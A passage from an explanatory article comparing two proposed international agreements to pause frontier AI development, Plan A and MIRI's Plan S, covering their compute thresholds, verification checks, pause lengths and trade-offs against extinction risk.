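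Researchers outside government have drafted possible agreements. Lifland wants the United States to pause and then negotiate one of two, Plan A or Plan S. Plan A is the AI Futures Project's scenario for an agreement between the United States and China. Plan S is a draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

| | Plan A | Plan S |
|---|---|---|
| When frontier development stops | 2035, after an agreement in 2029 | As soon as governments put the agreement into effect |
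| How capable AI becomes first | As good as top human experts | Close to its level when they sign |
| How long the pause lasts | Five years | Until superintelligence is safe to build, perhaps decades |
| Main checks | Declared computing power, chip counts, audits of data centres, open research | Chip tracking, inspectors at data centres, a ban on some research |

Plan S would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit that companies already exceed. Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24. People could go on using existing models. New training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could admit other powerful states. As a last resort, its members would disrupt dangerous projects in countries that refused to join.

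Scher and colleagues accept that under their plan the world would give up some benefits of AI, the United States would lose its lead, and inspections might leak secrets or help authoritarian governments. They judge these drawbacks less serious than the risk of extinction, which they think is unacceptable even at 10 per cent. Someone who thinks that risk is far lower, or expects AI to save many lives soon, could reasonably reject the plan even if every country would obey it.

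Plan A lets people benefit from much stronger AI before the pause, but inspectors would then have to detect secret work by systems as capable as the best human researchers. Its five-year pause would also last more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example. Plan S would stop development before AI can do most of the research by itself, and its caps on chip production would give both sides longer to respond to a breach. According to the proposal, Plan S would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but the political will does not yet exist. The proposal therefore also includes a version that governments could introduce in stages.
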